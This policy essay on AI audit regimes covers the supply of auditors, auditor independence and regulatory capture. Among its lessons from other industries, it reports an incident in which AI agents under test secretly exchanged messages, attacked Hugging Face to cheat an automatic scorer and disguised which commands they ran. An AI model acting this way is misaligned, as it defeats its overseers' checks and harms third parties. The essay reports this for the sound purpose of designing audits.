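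The UK AI Security Institute has one of the largest government testing staffs, with more than 100 technical employees. Some of them study new safeguards instead of testing companies' models, so fewer are available to test models during a sudden rush of releases.

Credentials are a poor guide to the supply of frontier auditors. Neither ISACA's advanced AI audit certificate nor the AI governance certificate from the privacy association IAPP shows that its holder can find a dangerous ability in a model. The ISACA certificate usefully adds AI knowledge to audit skills, but it is open only to people who already hold an audit or accounting qualification, such as CPA, so evaluators without one cannot take it (ISACA, *Six additional global credentials now included among prerequisites*). The IAPP certificate is open to a wider range of professions (IAPP, 2024). AlgeriaTech reports that fewer than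 4,000 people hold it, but this figure is doubtful because other reports give 4,000 as the number who signed up for the training.

### What one deep investigation costs

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The AI agents taking the test were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for ways to cheat the test's automatic scorer. OpenAI let outsiders investigate the incident.

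Three people carried out METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, because OpenAI invited them back twice, first to answer questions about its data and then to give them a fuller set of records. They studied more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

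METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free credits to run OpenAI's models. If the three investigators had worked full time for the four weeks between their first visit and publication, at $400,000 a year each, their labor would have cost about $92,000, less than a quarter of the value of the credits. The credits were also worth about 13 times what the Pentagon expected a small contractor to pay a cybersecurity assessment firm.

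Even so, the inquiry was narrow. It mostly covered one week and left out earlier incidents during training, a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems and the quality of OpenAI's response. OpenAI's own investigation used 3 million hours of computing on specialized chips. Experts consulted for Fortune's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026) valued that computing at $4 million to $15 million, most likely about $7 million.

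METR wants future investigators to be able to run every model involved, try to reproduce the behavior, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. For the most thorough investigations, METR suggests retraining models without some of the data to see what caused the behavior. A small auditor could not afford this unless the developer supplied the computing or the law made the developer pay for it. If a legislature budgets only for auditors' salaries, it could end up with qualified investigators who cannot run the experiments.

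### Data protection officers

Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, shows how quickly a mandate can fill a new post. Since May 2018 it has required public bodies, and companies whose main business involves large-scale monitoring or sensitive data, to appoint a data protection officer. The officer advises the organization, checks its compliance and deals with the regulator.

In 2016, the IAPP forecast that the GDPR would require at least 28,000 data protection officers, and it later raised its forecast to 75,000 worldwide. By 2019, it estimated that 500,000 organizations in Europe had registered one. The forecasts count officers while the 2019 estimate counts organizations, and companies in a group can share an officer, as can clients of the same consultant. But even if the average officer served three organizations, there would have been about 167,000 officers, more than twice the higher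 forecast.

Most of these people were already in the workforce. Germany had required similar officers for decades, and elsewhere a company could give the title to a lawyer, a compliance manager or someone in IT. The law requires expert knowledge of data protection but no exam or license, so employers could fill the posts quickly.

The rules require the officers to report to top management and bar employers from telling them how to do the job or dismissing them for doing it. European regulators surveyed more than 17,000 organizations and officers in 2023, and most of the officers said they had the skills they needed and received regular training. But the regulators also found that some officers had too little time or money, conflicting duties, or no regular access to senior management. In 2020, Belgium's regulator fined the telecom company Proximus €50,000 because its officer also ran compliance,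 risk management and audit, and so had to supervise those departments' decisions.

AI laws that require companies to name a responsible executive will probably produce similar results. Companies will fill the job quickly, often with someone they already employ. That person's power to stop a release will depend on the rest of the law and on the company, and counting job titles will not measure it.

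### Medical device certifiers

The EU's medical device rules had the opposite problem. Before a manufacturer can sell most higher-risk devices in the EU, a private certifier called a notified body must approve them. Some certifiers had been lax. In one scandal, a French company filled breast implants with industrial silicone while holding a valid certificate. The EU responded in 2017 with stricter device rules and made every certifier reapply for permission to work.

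| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2017 | The EU adopts the new rules, to apply from May 2020 |
| January 2019 | The first certifier gains approval |
| April 2020 | The EU postpones the rules by a year because of the pandemic |
| May 2021 | The rules start with about 20 approved certifiers, compared with more than 50 under the old rules |
| October 2022 | Certifiers have received 8,120 applications and issued 1,990 certificates |
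| March 2023 | The EU gives older devices until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk, instead of May 2024 |

Approving certifiers was slow because teams of national and European experts had to examine each one, which often took more than a year. An approved certifier also needed engineers and doctors who understood the devices, and each certificate typically took 13 to 18 months. More than 20,000 old certificates were due to expire by May 2024. The European Commission expected certifiers to have issued only about 7,000 new ones by then, and feared that hospitals would lose devices they relied on.

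The mandate eventually increased the number of certifiers, to about 50 by 2025. But manufacturers that had paid early for the new certificate gained little from it, because competitors could keep selling under the old one for several more years. Companies that expect the next deadline to be postponed too therefore have reason to wait.

The EU reduced this problem by attaching conditions to the 2023 extension. A manufacturer had to apply to a certifier by May 2024 and sign a contract with one by September 2024. Certifiers could then see how much work was coming and hire for it. A government that has to postpone an AI audit requirement could likewise give extra time only to developers that have already hired an auditor.

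The two European cases suggest that a mandate quickly fills jobs that resemble existing ones. Defense cybersecurity assessors also fit this pattern, though their numbers grew quickly before their mandate took effect. Jobs that require rare expertise and strict approval fill much more slowly, as happened with the certifiers. The clinical trial workforce developed over decades and had published standards to learn from. A mandate will probably increase the number of AI governance auditors quickly, but probably not the number of frontier model evaluators.

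### Certifiers under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets strict requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help control medical devices. It requires outside certification mainly for some biometric systems, such as facial recognition, and for products that already need it under other laws. This limits the demand for certifiers, since developers of other high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, can assess their own.

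A shortage looks most likely in the second group. A company with an AI system that reads X-rays will often need a medical device certifier that also understands machine learning, so the organizations that spent years clearing the device backlog will have to compete with AI developers for staff.

Many EU countries missed the August 2025 deadline to name the authorities that approve certifiers, and the technical standards that certifiers would use were also behind schedule. The European Commission responded in November 2025 by proposing to postpone the high-risk rules. The rules for uses such as hiring would move from August 2026 to December 2027 at the latest, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on these dates in 2026.

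The most capable general-purpose models come under separate rules, with no certifier. Under a voluntary code of practice that the EU published in July 2025, their developers should use independent outside evaluators unless they have searched properly and failed to find qualified ones. This exception avoids punishing developers for a shortage they did not cause, but it also removes some of the pressure to end it, because a developer that offers evaluators poor pay or little access may fail to find any and so qualify for the exception.

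### Ways to increase the supply

The UK government wants to build an AI assurance profession without requiring anyone to use its services. Its 2025 roadmap considered certifying individual auditors, certifying the methods they use and accrediting the firms that employ them. It chose to begin with individuals because certifying methods could lock in practices that are still changing, and accrediting firms requires standards that mostly don't exist yet.

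In June 2026 the government launched a consortium to do the work. BCS, the professional body for computing, leads it, and the other members include the national accreditation service, the national standards body and the Ada Lovelace Institute (*AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly*). In its first year the consortium will write a code of ethics, a skills framework and guidance on what information auditors need from clients. It will probably also propose a public register of professionals. The trade association techUK expects AI auditing to be the first specialty with its own certification (*DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, 2026).

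This should help employers tell a trained auditor from someone with little training. But the code is voluntary, and a student deciding whether to spend two years qualifying still has to guess how many clients there will be. In an interview cited by Computer Weekly, a person who works on AI audit certification told the Ada Lovelace Institute that widespread mandatory audits would be the simplest way to create a profession.

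The UK government is also offering £11 million through an AI Assurance Innovation Fund. According to OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), the money will support research, prototypes and pilot projects. It could produce better testing tools, but it isn't designed to pay for training, and it is only about 1% of the yearly value the government attributes to the assurance industry.

AICPA, the professional body for US accountants, has a joint offering with AIUC, a startup that certifies AI agents against its own standard. The partnership makes sense because AICPA's members know how to collect evidence and sign a report that others will rely on, while AIUC's standard covers the ways AI agents fail. The offering will probably be most useful to businesses buying customer service or office software. Judging whether a new frontier model could help make a weapon requires different experts.

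Training grants would address a problem that certificates don't, which is that audit firms can lose money on training when AI developers hire away their evaluators. Suppose a firm spends $200,000 training an evaluator, who then brings in $120,000 a year more than the firm pays in salary and other costs. The firm would recover its money within two years. But if there is a 50% chance that a developer hires the evaluator away after one year, the firm can expect to earn only $180,000 over those two years, so it won't offer the training. A $50,000 grant would make the training worthwhile. The government could require the evaluator to repay part of the grant if they left for a developer too soon.

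Money cannot speed up every part of training. Many junior researchers want to enter AI safety, but few experienced people are available to supervise them. Suppose ten experts can each train two people at a time, and training takes two years. If new experts then train others at the same rate, there will be 30 experts after two years and 90 after four. A law that needs 60 experts would fail if it took effect in two years but could work if it took effect in four.

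Phased deadlines can give auditors time to gain experience, provided that the early phases create paid work. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that the law takes effect in January 2027, with many of its duties starting in 2028. Developers could use the year between for practice audits, which would give auditors experience before their conclusions become public. If developers wait until late 2027 to look for an auditor, auditors will not get that experience.

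### Would audits take researchers away from better work?

If the Illinois law covers eight developers and a thorough audit takes ten people four months, the audits would need about 27 full-time staff a year. If all of them came from the 600 technical safety workers counted in 2025, that would be 4.5% of the field, and probably a larger share of its most experienced people. Some of them might otherwise have spent that time developing better ways to test models instead of doing procedural checks, such as whether a committee had kept minutes.

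Dividing the work sensibly would prevent much of this. Ordinary auditors can check minutes, dates and access logs. If each team of ten had seven auditors and three researchers, all eight audits would need only eight full-time researchers. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* also estimates that the number of technical staff has been growing by 21% a year, which would bring the total to about 1,060 by 2028 if that continued. The worry is more serious if laws require the same evidence in several formats, or if their wording rewards long reports over difficult tests.

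Demand could also rise well beyond what one yearly audit requires. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier AI companies, with access similar to that of the companies' own risk teams. If eight developers each took in five permanent evaluators, that would require another 40 people.

Government would probably lose more staff than research would. An experienced tester at CAISI might earn $180,000 and get an offer of $350,000 from a private verification firm. If enough testers accepted such offers, officials could no longer tell which firms were doing good work. The FRONTIER Act would increase this risk because its licensing office and its private verifiers would recruit from the same small group at about the same time. Congress could allow higher pay for government testers and have the licensing office hire its own experts before issuing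 its first license.

Mandates could also increase the number of researchers. Many people who could do this work now build products because those jobs are easier to find and pay better. An audit requirement would give some of them a stable job in safety, and auditing several developers from the inside could teach them which problems most need research. This depends on the audits being technical, not just reviews of policy documents.

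### How much of an audit can AI do?

Large investigations already depend on AI tools. If a person needed four hours to read each of METR's 1,300 transcripts, three people would have taken about ten months. METR published its report within a month because it handed much of the reading to AI agents. OpenAI's staff did the same with more than 7 billion log entries.

The tools were not fully reliable. METR described its AI agents as "often-unreliable," and the system it used to sort messages had particular trouble telling attempts to trick the scorer from attempts to tamper with records. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, an agent had disguised which command it ran. Even a tool that interprets transcripts well will miss this if it assumes they are accurate.

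People can check a sample of the tool's work, but this reliably catches only frequent mistakes. If a tool misreads 10% of transcripts, an investigator who rereads 50 at random is almost certain to find an error. If it misreads 1%, there is a 60% chance that all 50 will look fine, and the misread transcripts might be the ones that matter most.

An auditor also has to choose which AI to trust. California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI* notes that METR's investigation used a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. Related models may share blind spots, and one might conceivably be lenient when assessing another. A rival company's model would avoid this, but developers will hesitate to let a competitor's system read their confidential records. A capable model that the auditor can download and run on a secure computer may be the best compromise.

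AI could soon replace much of the human work in routine checks. It can compare the version of a model that staff tested with the version they released, or find every promise in a safety framework and look for evidence that the company kept it. This would make audits cheaper and let auditors check every record instead of a sample. AI is less useful where the records are incomplete. Chiodo argues that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents can be as useless as none. In an interview, an engineer may explain something that no log would show, such as that everyone ignores a certain alarm.

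The savings could also prolong the shortage of experts. Junior auditors usually learn by doing the routine checks that AI will take over. If firms stop hiring juniors, fewer people will gain the judgment needed to question an AI tool's conclusions. Audit firms may therefore have to pay beginners to repeat some of the AI's work, to train them and to catch the AI's mistakes.

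## Can an auditor paid by the company report honestly?

A skilled auditor who reports a serious problem can lose the client for it. In most audit markets, including those AI laws are creating, the company chooses its auditor, pays the fee and can hire someone else next year. The auditor therefore has a reason to be lenient even without a bribe or a threat.

Letting a company choose its auditor makes audits less reliable even if every auditor is honest. Suppose a model is unsafe, and an honest auditor has a 30% chance of missing the problem. The developer asks five auditors for their first impressions and hires the one with the most favorable view. If the auditors' mistakes are independent, there is an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) that at least one of them misses the problem, so the developer would usually get a report that is wrong but that the auditor sincerely believes.

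The best evidence on how to make auditors more honest comes from factories in western India.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Since 1996 the state had required many of its dirtier plants to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visited the plant three times a year, measured the pollution in its wastewater and chimneys, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator.

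This system had some of the safeguards that people now propose for AI. The regulator certified auditors, made them renew the certificate every two years and could disqualify them for false reports. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But the plants chose and paid their auditors, and the fee averaged about $480. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about $800, which means that many auditors cannot have taken all the measurements.

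The experiment covered 473 plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly chose 233 for new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, at a price it negotiated | A central pool, at a fixed $900 |
| Rechecks | Very little oversight | Engineers repeated 20% of the readings in unannounced visits |
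| Pay for accuracy | None | From the second year, $700 to $1,050, depending on how well the auditor's readings matched the rechecks |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for soot and dust, usually by a small margin. When independent engineers measured the same chimneys, 59% of the readings were over the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant complied. The new rules cut these false reports by 80%.

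Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules. The increase therefore can't be explained only by more honest firms joining the experiment.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the research network that the four economists belong to, puts the reduction at 28%. Most of the reduction came from a few very dirty plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

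The way the regulator enforced its limits probably explains this. When its own inspectors found pollution more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or cut off its power more than 70% of the time, but it did so less than 10% of the time for plants just over the limit. Honest audits changed what plants did only where a bad report was likely to have consequences. The FRONTIER Act may have the same weakness, because it has no specific fine for a developer that rejects its verifier's advice.

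### Which change made the difference?

The experiment shows that the four changes worked as a package, but not how much each contributed, because every plant under the new rules got all four. Accuracy pay is a partial exception because it began a year after the other changes. Reported pollution at the plants under the new rules then rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants, which suggests that accuracy pay made auditors more truthful. But the researchers did not randomize the timing, so something else that changed that year could be partly responsible.

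The changes probably depended on each other. An auditor assigned at random but paid $480 would still have to invent readings. A well-paid auditor whom nobody rechecked could keep the fee and still invent readings, or take a side payment from the plant. And if plants still chose their auditors, those known for leniency would still win clients. A government that copies only one of the changes should not expect an 80% drop in false reports.

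Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new rules cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300. They also warn that the effect might weaken over time, for example if auditors and recheckers began to collude.

Gujarat adopted the changes statewide in 2015, and its software now assigns auditors at random. According to 3ie's *Improved Gujarat’s third-party environmental audit norms*, the state scheme also includes a preset fee and rechecks. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports that India's 2025 national audit rules also assign auditors at random and bar them from projects where they have personal or financial ties. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that the national scheme still needs a central fee pool so that companies do not pay their auditors directly.

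### Financial auditors after Enron

The United States tried a milder reform in financial auditing. The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding large debts. In 2000 its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from consulting and other work for it. An auditor who challenged Enron's accounts could therefore have cost Andersen the consulting income as well as the audit fee.

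Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act barred audit firms from selling many other services to the companies they audit, such as designing financial software. It moved the power to hire and fire the auditor from managers to a committee of independent directors. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms and can punish them.

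The company still chooses and pays its auditor. Duflo and colleagues note that three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) wanted to require companies to change audit firms regularly, but Congress did not. Large audit firms told GAO in 2003 that switching firms would raise the cost of the first year's audit by more than 20%, because the new firm would have to learn the client's business.

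Inspections seem to improve audits even when the client pays the auditor. The accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux studied foreign companies listed in the United States, some of whose auditors worked in countries that kept PCAOB inspectors out. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Countries that admit inspectors may differ in other ways, so this evidence is weaker than a randomized experiment.

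The inspectors still find that auditors often sign off without enough evidence, as they did in 46% of the audits inspected in 2023 and 39% in 2024. These figures probably overstate the rate across all audits, because inspectors concentrate on riskier ones.

Inspections also depend on audit firms not knowing in advance which audits will be examined. KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, paid a $50 million penalty in 2019 after senior staff obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine and improved the paperwork for some of those audits.

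The reform also had drawbacks. In an SEC survey published in 2009, companies estimated that complying with the act's rules on financial controls cost them an average of about $2.3 million a year. More than 600 small audit firms left the market after the act passed. The accounting researchers Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found that these firms tended to be weaker than those that stayed. Financial auditing could manage without them, but AI auditing has so few qualified firms that losing many would leave too few to do the work.

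### When buyers want a lenient grade too

Investors usually want a company's accounts to be accurate, but before the 2008 financial crisis, many buyers of mortgage securities had a reason to want high credit ratings even if the ratings were inaccurate.

A credit rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors used to pay for the grades, but Moody's began charging borrowers instead in 1970, and Standard & Poor's did the same in 1974. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the grades that both agencies gave to the same bonds. Moody's grades were higher while it alone charged borrowers, and Standard & Poor's grades rose to the same level after it switched.

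Regulation then gave buyers a reason to prefer high ratings. Under rules that took effect in 2002, an American bank that bought $1 million of mortgage securities with a top rating had to fund $16,000 of the purchase with its own capital. If the securities had the lowest investment-grade rating, it needed $80,000. A generous rating therefore helped the bank as well as the seller, and an agency with strict standards could expect to lose business. The government's inquiry into the crisis found that Moody's gave its top rating to 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006. It later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities that received that rating that year.

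A safety certificate that protects AI companies in court could create similar demand. Developers would want the certificate for that protection, and business customers might want it to show that they had chosen their software carefully. Neither would necessarily lose much if the certificate were wrong and a third party were harmed. The government therefore needs to check certifiers more carefully when their certificates provide more legal protection.

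### How the AI rules compare

The table compares AI audit rules with the Gujarat experiment. It also includes the EU's Digital Services Act, which has detailed rules on auditors' independence.

| Rule | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Can pay depend on the result? | Does anyone recheck the work? | Who gets the full report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat experiment | Random assignment | Central pool | Only on accuracy | Yes, 20% of readings | Plant and regulator |
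| EU Digital Services Act | Platform | Platform | No | Regulators can investigate | Platform and regulators |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Developer | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other | Not required | Developer; the state gets a redacted copy |
| FRONTIER Act (bill), rules for IVOs | Developer | Developer | Left to later regulations | If the Under Secretary orders it | Developer and Commerce Department |
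| California SB 813 | Company | Company | No | Not required | Company |
| White House Accord | Company | Company, presumably | Not specified | Not specified | Board committee receives the auditor's findings |

All five AI and platform rules let the company choose its auditor. Weil points out that the same would typically be true of Connecticut's new pilot program, which lets the state approve up to five IVOs. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, a critique of New York's frontier AI law, argues that conflict-of-interest rules cannot remove the bias as long as developers pick their own assessors. Gujarat's old system supports this, since it produced false reports despite certification, rotation and penalties. But evidence on financial auditors suggests that regular inspections can reduce the bias.

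The column on rechecks is therefore the most worrying. New York City's experience with its hiring law shows why rechecks are needed, since the state comptroller's staff found possible violations that the city's reviewers had missed. Rechecks will be difficult in Illinois because officials there will routinely see only redacted reports.

The White House Accord has the biggest gaps. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) criticizes it for not defining who may do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. For example, a firm could help design a developer's safeguards and then report that they work, or agree to leave the biggest risks out of the assessment. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, and would gain from the minimum qualifications the article recommends. The criticism is still correct, but Desai's remedies, which include disclosure,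 accreditation and quality reviews, would leave the developer choosing and paying the assessor.

An independent auditor can also report honestly on the wrong things. In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that badly designed assessments could overlook the main causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies better than the public. Each could happen under rules that legislators have passed or considered. A compliance audit covers the tests a developer promised to run, even if those tests miss the greatest danger. The Illinois law counts only large single incidents as catastrophic, so its definition excludes the harm a chatbot does to vulnerable users one at a time. Early versions of California's SB 813 would have made it harder for people harmed by a certified developer's system to win in court.

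### Dependence without a fee

Some evaluators take no payment from AI companies, which removes one source of pressure. METR, for example, did not charge OpenAI for its July investigation, although it used free credits to run the company's models. But only the developer can give evaluators the access they need to its models, and a developer that dislikes one report can refuse access for the next.

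The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organizations, has published minimum conditions for independence called AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that they leave large gaps. They do not cover an evaluator's recent employment at an AI company or a pending job offer from one. Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who, during an assessment, receives a job offer from the company being assessed at four times their salary plus shares. The conditions also allow an evaluator's donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and they cannot stop an evaluator from worrying about future access.

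These policy gaps do not show that any evaluator has softened a report. But the job offer is realistic, because AI developers pay well and recruit from the same small field as evaluators. Sarbanes-Oxley addresses a similar problem by barring an audit firm from auditing a company for a year if one of the firm's auditors leaves to become that company's chief executive or finance chief. AI rules could cover anyone who takes a job with a developer soon after assessing it, but the ban should apply to the person rather than the firm, because suspending one of only three or four qualified firms could leave a developer without an auditor.

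A large accounting firm can survive the loss of an AI client much more easily than a small evaluator can. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes many small evaluators as vulnerable to financial dependence on the companies they assess.

### Could a regulator assign AI auditors at random?

Random assignment worked in Gujarat because dozens of audit firms could take the same readings. But perhaps only three or four firms can test a frontier model thoroughly. If one of them also works for a rival developer and another helped design the safeguards, the regulator has only one or two left to choose from.

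Every new auditor also needs time to learn a developer's systems, and the developer has to trust more people with secrets that a rival or a foreign government would like to steal. Duflo and colleagues recognize the problem of learning time and suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when learning about a client is expensive. A three-year assignment would also let fewer firms see the secrets.

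Developers will sometimes have good reasons to reject a particular auditor, so the regulator could allow each developer one veto. Suppose there are five licensed auditors. Two are known to be lenient and would miss a dangerous flaw 60% of the time, while the other three would miss it 10% of the time. A developer that wanted a clean report and could choose freely would hire a lenient one. Random assignment would cut the chance of missing the flaw from 60% to 30%. If the developer vetoed one of the strict auditors, the chance would rise only to 35%.

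Random assignment of rating agencies has failed once in Congress. In 2010 the Senate voted to have a board assign agencies to grade certain complex securities, but the final law ordered only a study, and the SEC never adopted the idea. The largest agencies and the agencies' customers had reasons to oppose it, and AI developers would probably oppose a similar rule for the same reasons.

### Partial remedies

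A regulator could pay the auditors while still letting developers choose them. If eight developers each paid $5 million a year into a pool, the regulator could use it to pay every auditor a fixed fee high enough to cover difficult tests. Developers could then no longer bargain the price down until the auditor had to do less thorough work, as seems to have happened in Gujarat, but an auditor could still be lenient in order to be chosen again.

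The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body to handle evaluators' accreditation, funding and independence. It exaggerates when it argues that AI safety claims rest entirely on tests by the companies or by vendors they select, since CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute also test models. But developers agree to those government tests voluntarily, so the tests could not replace audits required by law.

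Rechecking some of an auditor's tests would be easier to introduce than assigning auditors at random. Suppose an auditor reports 50 tests but skipped ten of them and made up the results. If government testers repeated ten of the 50, chosen at random, they would have about a 92% chance of including at least one fake. They could work on the developer's premises, so no secrets would have to leave the building. The regulator should choose the tests only after the auditor has filed the report, so that the auditor can't find out in advance which ones will be repeated, as KPMG did with inspections of its audits.

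Repeating an auditor's tests will catch invented results more easily than bad judgment. Gujarat's engineers could compare two readings from the same chimney, but two experts can honestly disagree about whether an AI safeguard is good enough. This also makes it hard to copy Gujarat's practice of paying auditors for accuracy, because the regulator would have to know the right answer.

One way to check auditors is to plant a fault for them to find. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which failed, could use the model but could not examine its inner workings or training data. A licensing agency could give auditors similar tests and publish the results. But auditors who knew they were being tested would try hard, so the tests would measure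 their skill better than their honesty with a paying client.

Weil would replace auditors chosen by developers with insurers, who would lose their own money if they understated a risk. That would give them a stronger incentive to be honest than most auditors have. But insurers currently offer far too little cover for an AI catastrophe, so insurance could not replace audits soon.

Without a new law, each company that signed the White House Accord could let its independent board committee choose, pay and dismiss the outside auditor, as Sarbanes-Oxley requires for financial audits. The directors would still care about the company's profits, but an executive who wanted to launch a model could no longer fire the auditor for objecting.

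## When do regulators resist capture?

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry's efforts steer regulation away from the public interest and toward the industry's. Honest auditors achieve little if the officials who read their reports want to please the industry. AI developers have good reason to seek those officials' favor, because a lenient regulator can spare them delays that would cost far more than an audit.

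### Why an industry might want regulation

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit." He expected industries to prefer rules that keep rivals out over cash from the government, because cash would soon attract new companies to share it. His example was the quota on imported oil, which cost Americans at least $5 billion a year. Refiners would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash if they had not had to share it with every new refiner.

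Voters let capture happen because each has so little at stake. Suppose a rule costs each of 100 million people $3 a year and earns ten companies $20 million each. The companies will gladly spend millions defending the rule, while a citizen who took a day off work to study it would lose much more than $3.

Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking business from railroads. Trucks competed best on short trips, so railroads stood to lose more business in states where the average rail journey was short, and those states did set lower limits. Limits were higher in states with more trucks on farms, where more farmers wanted heavy trucks. Together with road quality, these factors explained about half of the variation in limits for four-wheeled trucks.

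Stigler's article convinced many economists that regulatory capture was nearly inevitable and that the remedy was to deregulate. Carrigan and Coglianese's *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* points out that the article never used the phrase "regulatory capture."

### A stricter test

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, criticize Stigler and his followers for inferring a rule's purpose from who benefited. Every rule benefits somebody, so this method will find capture almost anywhere. They argue that anyone who alleges capture should explain what the public interest required, then show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry, and that the industry deliberately did something that could plausibly have caused the move.

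Some famous cases fail this test. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more frequencies to broadcasters, which protected existing stations from competition, and scholars long cited the decision as capture. But listeners and radio manufacturers also supported it. *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, by Moss and Carpenter, reports that a closer look at the history found no sign of improper pressure from the stations.

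Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture from strong capture. Suppose a safety rule would prevent $100 million of harm a year and costs $60 million to follow. If industry influence reduces the benefit to $75 million, the capture is weak because the rule is still worth having, and the government should repair it. If the benefit falls to $50 million, the capture is strong, and the public would be better off repealing or replacing the rule.

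Industries today want less regulation more often than they want more. Carpenter and Moss call it corrosive capture when a company, against the public interest, gets a rule weakened or left unenforced. For AI, this would include an audit law that lets developers choose easy standards, or a testing agency too small to test properly.

### Money, information and outlook

The most familiar way to influence a regulator is with money, such as campaign donations to the politicians who oversee it or the prospect of well-paid jobs for its staff. Outright bribery is probably rare in the United States.

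A company can also gain influence by knowing more than the regulator. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to capture because it changes quickly, a few companies hold most of the resources, and officials who recognize their own ignorance turn to those companies for help. Open Contracting Partnership's *Procuring AI is a risky activity* compares buying AI with buying toys. A school that buys toys does not test the paint, because it can rely on standards and certificates. Public agencies that buy AI have no settled equivalent, so suppliers can offer their own standards and quality checks that favor their products.

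Officials can also come to see the world as the industry does, which the legal scholar James Kwak calls cultural capture. An official who spends every day with AI engineers may start to treat a short delay as a serious harm and dismiss the risk of a rare disaster as science fiction. Cultural capture is hard to prove because the official sincerely believes that what helps the industry helps the public, and that belief may be correct.

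### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an airliner's design before airlines can fly passengers in it. The agency has never had enough engineers to check every part, so it lets some private engineers make findings on its behalf. For decades it appointed many of these engineers itself, and they dealt directly with FAA staff. From 2009, Boeing chose and managed them. An FAA office with a few dozen staff eventually oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees in this system.

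The FAA delegated more of the 737 MAX certification work to Boeing as the project went on. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA had at first delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing's unit, and 79 of 91 by November 2016.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled in some steep maneuvers. Boeing added software called MCAS that moved part of the tail to push the nose down. Originally, MCAS could move the tail by 0.6 degrees and worked only at high speed. In 2016 Boeing changed it to work at low speed too and to move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees each time, relying on a single sensor.

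Boeing also wanted to spare airlines the expense of training pilots in a simulator. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the FAA required such training. The FAA group that decided on training did not know how powerful the MCAS software had become when it agreed that Boeing could leave it out of the pilots' manual. According to the inspector general, FAA flight test staff knew about the change, but the people responsible for pilot training and some key certification engineers did not.

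In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings caused MCAS to repeatedly push down the noses of two Boeing 737 MAX planes. Both crashed, killing 346 people. After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. The agency warned pilots but let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

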